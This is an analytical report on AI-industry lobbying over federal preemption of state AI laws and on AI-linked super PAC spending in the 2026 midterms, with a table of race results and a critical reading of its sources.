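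Critics also respond that a16z is a poor spokesman for small companies. It has stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and Elon Musk's xAI, and has backed 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies with venture funding, according to PitchBook data in Birnbaum and Seddiq's story. Masnick (2026) wrote in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that the Little Tech agenda "always rang hollow" because Andreessen is on Meta's board. The firm also has not lobbied for antitrust action against the largest technology companies.

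Still, a16z's positions sometimes differ from Big Tech's. Birnbaum and Seddiq's sources said that Microsoft and Amazon had told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on a federal standard, while a16z rejected anything with significant new rules for developers, which annoyed some of its allies' lobbyists. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, said on the record that big companies can afford such compromises and startups can't. Because a16z invests in both, it has reason to oppose the rules either way, so its Little Tech argument can be sincere while also serving its interests.

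### How much the anonymous sources can establish

An aide who spoke on the record about the calls to McCune would risk their job. Without anonymous sources, Birnbaum could have reported on spending and job histories but not on the calls.

Readers can't judge the motives of unnamed sources. A former official might resent a16z, or might be a friend of McCune's who thinks a reputation for power is good for a lobbyist. Several aides in different institutions are less likely to share a motive, so the claim about the calls is stronger than the claims about the veto and the executive order. Even so, each aide could speak only about the calls they knew of. The reporters generalized from those accounts when they wrote that a16z was "regularly" first, and they don't say how many people gave them.

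The named sources have interests too. Calidas called a16z perhaps the most powerful single lobbying organization he had seen in recent years, and his group raises its profile by taking on a formidable opponent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, spoke approvingly of a16z's readiness to deal with political risks early. Thierer is an ally of a16z on policy and cited an essay by McCune in testimony to a House committee.

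A larger problem is that access doesn't prove influence. Officials may have called McCune because they already agreed with him and wanted help. Birnbaum and Seddiq describe a16z as reinforcing, rather than creating, the administration's view that regulation would damage American competitiveness.

The journalist Russell Brandom has offered another explanation, that a16z succeeds because so few people push back. This seems partly right, because most rival venture capital firms spend little on lobbying and the bigger technology companies were more willing to make concessions. But the explanation fits the White House better than Congress, where governors, child safety groups and Trump's own populist supporters pushed back hard enough to stop preemption in the tax bill. McCune would reject the explanation altogether. He says a16z is catching up with a network of AI safety groups whose donors have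 spent far more over ten years.

If Brandom is right, the firm's influence should shrink as opposition grows. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that by September 2026 more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development, which a16z wants left unregulated.

### What happened to preemption in 2026

Events favored the firm at first. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override many state AI laws. McCune and Perault welcomed it, noting that it contained few rules on development. This fits what the two aides had said about the roadmap, though Trump had been calling for a single federal standard before a16z published anything. Perault also admitted on the podcast that "the general perception has moved against us" on preemption.

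The executive order may have had some effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

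Trump himself became less predictable. In early June he signed an order suggesting that AI companies give the government their newest models for a 30-day review before release. McCune and Perault had warned that even voluntary checks could work like a license if companies gained something valuable by passing them. A firm with a veto over AI policy would probably have blocked the order. The same month, Krishnan left the White House, though Sacks said he would keep advising it from outside. By then, Sacks had become co-chair of the advisory council that Andreessen sits on.

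The industry was splitting as well. Semafor reported that OpenAI, one of a16z's investments, was now urging Congress to build on existing state laws, including a fairly strict one in Illinois. Two groups backed by a16z disagreed on the Illinois bill, with an affiliate of Leading the Future supporting it and the American Innovators Network criticizing it. One reporter at the news site Puck read this as a16z hedging its bets.

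In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced on 23 July, which Obernolte's office called the FRONTIER Act, would regulate the developers of advanced models directly. It would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

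By the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. a16z had tried to prepare for Democratic control. An attendee told Birnbaum and Seddiq that Andreessen and another partner, Chris Dixon, took part in a policy conference with moderate House Democrats in spring 2025. But on 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would not preempt any state law that is more protective. States could then regulate the development of AI models more strictly than Congress does, which a16z has spent two years trying to prevent.

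## How AI companies argue in public and spend on elections

The argument over what a national AI law should contain also took place in public, and both sides were in Washington during the same week in late March 2026. Birnbaum and Seddiq reported on that week for Bloomberg, according to the byline on the story's syndicated text.

### A week of rival forums

OpenAI, Google and other large technology companies funded the Hill and Valley Forum, an invitation-only event that drew more than 1,000 people on 24 March. The speakers included OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and David Sacks, who had just left his job as White House AI czar. They praised President Trump and talked about staying ahead of China and getting the government, especially the military, to adopt AI faster. Two days later the AFL-CIO, the labor union federation, held a conference about workers losing their jobs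 to AI and possible safeguards. Its president, Liz Shuler, said technology companies were "basically running our government". She also said the federation hadn't planned its conference as a reply to the forum.

According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, industry and civil society agreed on one thing, that the federal government should set a national standard. But companies mostly want one because it would replace state laws, while someone worried about jobs or safety could support a federal minimum that states are free to exceed. Sacks predicted that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, but eight months later it had not passed a national standard.

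Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the reporters he had skipped the events because he was busy working, and that congressional staff would learn more about AI by staying home and using it. He may be right about learning, but the forum also put executives in the same room as lawmakers and officials for a day. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer spoke both there and at a festival where guests tried Meta's virtual reality glasses. The story is good evidence of how each side wanted Washington to think about AI, but it gives no example of anyone changing their mind.

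### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI's public message had changed considerably by then. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. *Congress Faces A.I. Learning Curve* (Ross and Small, 2023) called this an unusual request for an industry. Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those that could pose serious risks. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, liked the idea of guardrails but said nobody knew what they should be.

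Altman next testified on 8 May 2025, at a hearing about beating China. He told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, observed that AI safety was absent from this testimony, after coming up dozens of times in 2023.

By June 2026 Altman was in Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). This nearly reverses his 2023 licensing proposal, though OpenAI also asked Congress for more money so that the Commerce Department could test models. The company was preparing to go public, and Reuters pointed out that federal requirements could hurt profits by slowing releases. Altman's audience had also changed, from lawmakers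 worried about safety to lawmakers worried about China.

TIME reported in 2024 that AI companies were asking for lighter rules in private than in public. If OpenAI was among them, some of the apparent change in its position after 2023 may just be that it started saying in public what it had already been saying in private. Lobbying disclosure reports aren't enough to determine whether this happened.

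Anthropic's position changed less. In 2025 it lobbied members of Congress to vote against the tax bill that would have preempted state AI laws, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The lobbying was consistent with its public support for safety rules, and it annoyed White House officials, who also complained that the company had hired several people from the Biden administration. Albergotti doubted that the lobbying would make much difference, because preemption already faced major obstacles, but thought it might help Anthropic recruit researchers who value principle. The Senate did drop the provision, which is as consistent with his view as with the lobbying having worked. A company can also gain from rules it believes in, and a16z's complaint that big firms favor regulation they can afford and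 startups can't would apply to Anthropic as much as to Microsoft.

### The two networks

By the summer of 2026 these disagreements had moved into the midterm campaigns, which Birnbaum and Allison covered in their June article. Most of the money came from two networks with different goals.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single national law in place of state ones. It launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million together, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The Brockmans gave a separate $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through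 one called American Mission.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, wants tougher rules, including a requirement that companies tell the government about safety risks. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November.

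It is less clear whether Anthropic's money paid for campaigning. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) suggests that it did, but Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had barred the use of the money on elections. Public First Action still moved nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. If Public First Action followed Anthropic's condition, that $10 million came from other, undisclosed donors. A restricted gift can still help campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and so freeing unrestricted money for elections.

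Some of the donors are easier to trace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. OpenAI's president and some of the company's employees therefore funded opposing sides.

### Pledged, raised and spent

Published totals for AI election money range from under $30 million to $275 million. Most of the difference comes from mixing up what donors promised, what the groups received and what they spent.

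Birnbaum and Allison reported that the AI industry had pledged $275 million for federal and state races, about twice the $133 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent on congressional candidates in 2024. Birnbaum said in a television interview about the story that the total came from both the a16z-backed and the Anthropic-backed sides, so not all of it was meant to oppose regulation. Leading the Future alone planned to spend at least $125 million. The Innovation Council, the pro-Trump nonprofit associated with Sacks, discussed spending up to $100 million but hadn't spent anything on races when the article came out.

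Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the super PAC itself had raised a little over $50 million by the end of 2025, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The total, about $75 million, matches what Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave between them. The rest may have gone to affiliates that don't disclose their donors, or the announcement may have counted pledges, which donors can withdraw. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

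The best estimates of AI groups' spending on federal candidates range from $72 million to $79 million. Sataua used the higher figure, which covers 68 House and Senate seats and comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage used a different tracker, which had reached $72.3 million by 6 November. The trackers probably count different groups as AI groups, and both totals may rise because the final election reports weren't due until 3 December. Neither total includes spending on state races, such as the more than $1.3 million that Meta's political committee put into Texas legislative races in early March alone.

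In Gage's split of the $72.3 million, industry groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million on candidates and groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million, even though the side favoring stricter rules had raised less in disclosed donations by midyear. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found a similar figure for the industry side, just over $29 million. Curi reported $48 million for the safety side in October, but that includes donations by individuals as well as spending by groups.

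Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributed their caution to public anger at the industry. That explanation is plausible, since the networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries.

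### Alex Bores's race

Much of the primary money went to one House district in central Manhattan, New York's 12th. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination there, at first as a long shot. Leading the Future announced it would spend $10 million to stop him. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was entering the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

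Four months later the amounts were much larger:

- Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores.
- Public First had spent about $15 million for him.
- Other supporters, including a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total on his side to more than $20 million, by Birnbaum's count in the television interview.
- Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million toward the candidacy of Micah Lasher, another state legislator and a former aide of his.

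These sums come to about $38 million, which is consistent with Sataua's figure of more than $40 million in outside money for the whole race. Sledge puts the two AI networks' share at $21.3 million, a little below the $23 million calculated from the separate figures. The article disclosed Michael Bloomberg's contribution and that he founded the company that employs Birnbaum.

Bores, the candidate Leading the Future opposed, lost to Lasher in June. The network could call that a success, but Lasher had been the favorite from the start. He too campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted, so the network didn't obviously get a friendlier congressman for its $8.1 million. Its attacks also raised Bores's profile and brought him donations from technology workers and safety advocates around the country. The other side lost despite outspending Leading the Future by more than two to one.

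Birnbaum concluded in the interview that the companies had not necessarily won but had learned that rich opponents would now respond when they attacked a candidate. The donations support her conclusion. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving because of Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want candidates to fear AI money as they had feared crypto money in 2024.

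### The November results

The table lists the main general-election races in which either network had backed a candidate and the outcome was in some doubt. Most of the figures come from Sataua, but those for Alabama, Colorado and the North Carolina primary come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
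| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
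| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |

Estimates of the spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because the higher figure includes a separate super PAC that promotes data centers. By any of these estimates, the industry spent more backing her than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Gage counts three competitive November races in which Leading the Future backed a candidate, all of them losses, and lists Moskowitz, who won by about five points, among the network's wins.

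Party predicts these results much better than AI money does. Both Democrats in the table won, and five of the six Republicans lost. Public First is the most useful case because the network backed candidates from both parties with one set of aims. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener in California and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, while most of the Republicans lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

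The same caution applies to the most impressive record of the election. By Gage's count, all 11 general-election targets of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two newer groups that attack candidates friendly to the AI industry, lost. The 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

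Super PACs can also inflate their win rates by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as a model. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that its success rate was about 92%, a figure that includes the safe races. Donating to a sure winner may still earn goodwill, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

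The losses don't prove that the money did nothing, either. Graham might have lost by more without it, or by less. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have lost her votes. On the same day, voters in other states rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted for Congress, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Birnbaum and Allison reported that most ads from AI-funded super PACs outside New York didn't mention AI, so even if those ads changed votes, they didn't win anyone over to the industry's view of regulation.

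The money may have more effect on candidates than on voters. Birnbaum and Allison reported on two candidates who published articles praising AI in early 2026 and then received support from the super PAC Leading the Future. Jace Yarbrough, a Texas Republican, got $130,000 and won his primary runoff. Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Chicago, got more than $1.4 million and lost. The candidates may have written the articles to attract the money, but it is equally consistent with the order of events that the super PAC was looking for people who already agreed with it.

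Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who ran against Jackson, told the reporters that such spending has a "chilling effect" on state and local politicians who might otherwise regulate AI. Peters still voted in May for a bill requiring outside audits of AI developers. In June, Byron Donalds said that states should take the lead in regulating AI companies, even though Leading the Future had promised to spend $5 million on his campaign for governor of Florida.
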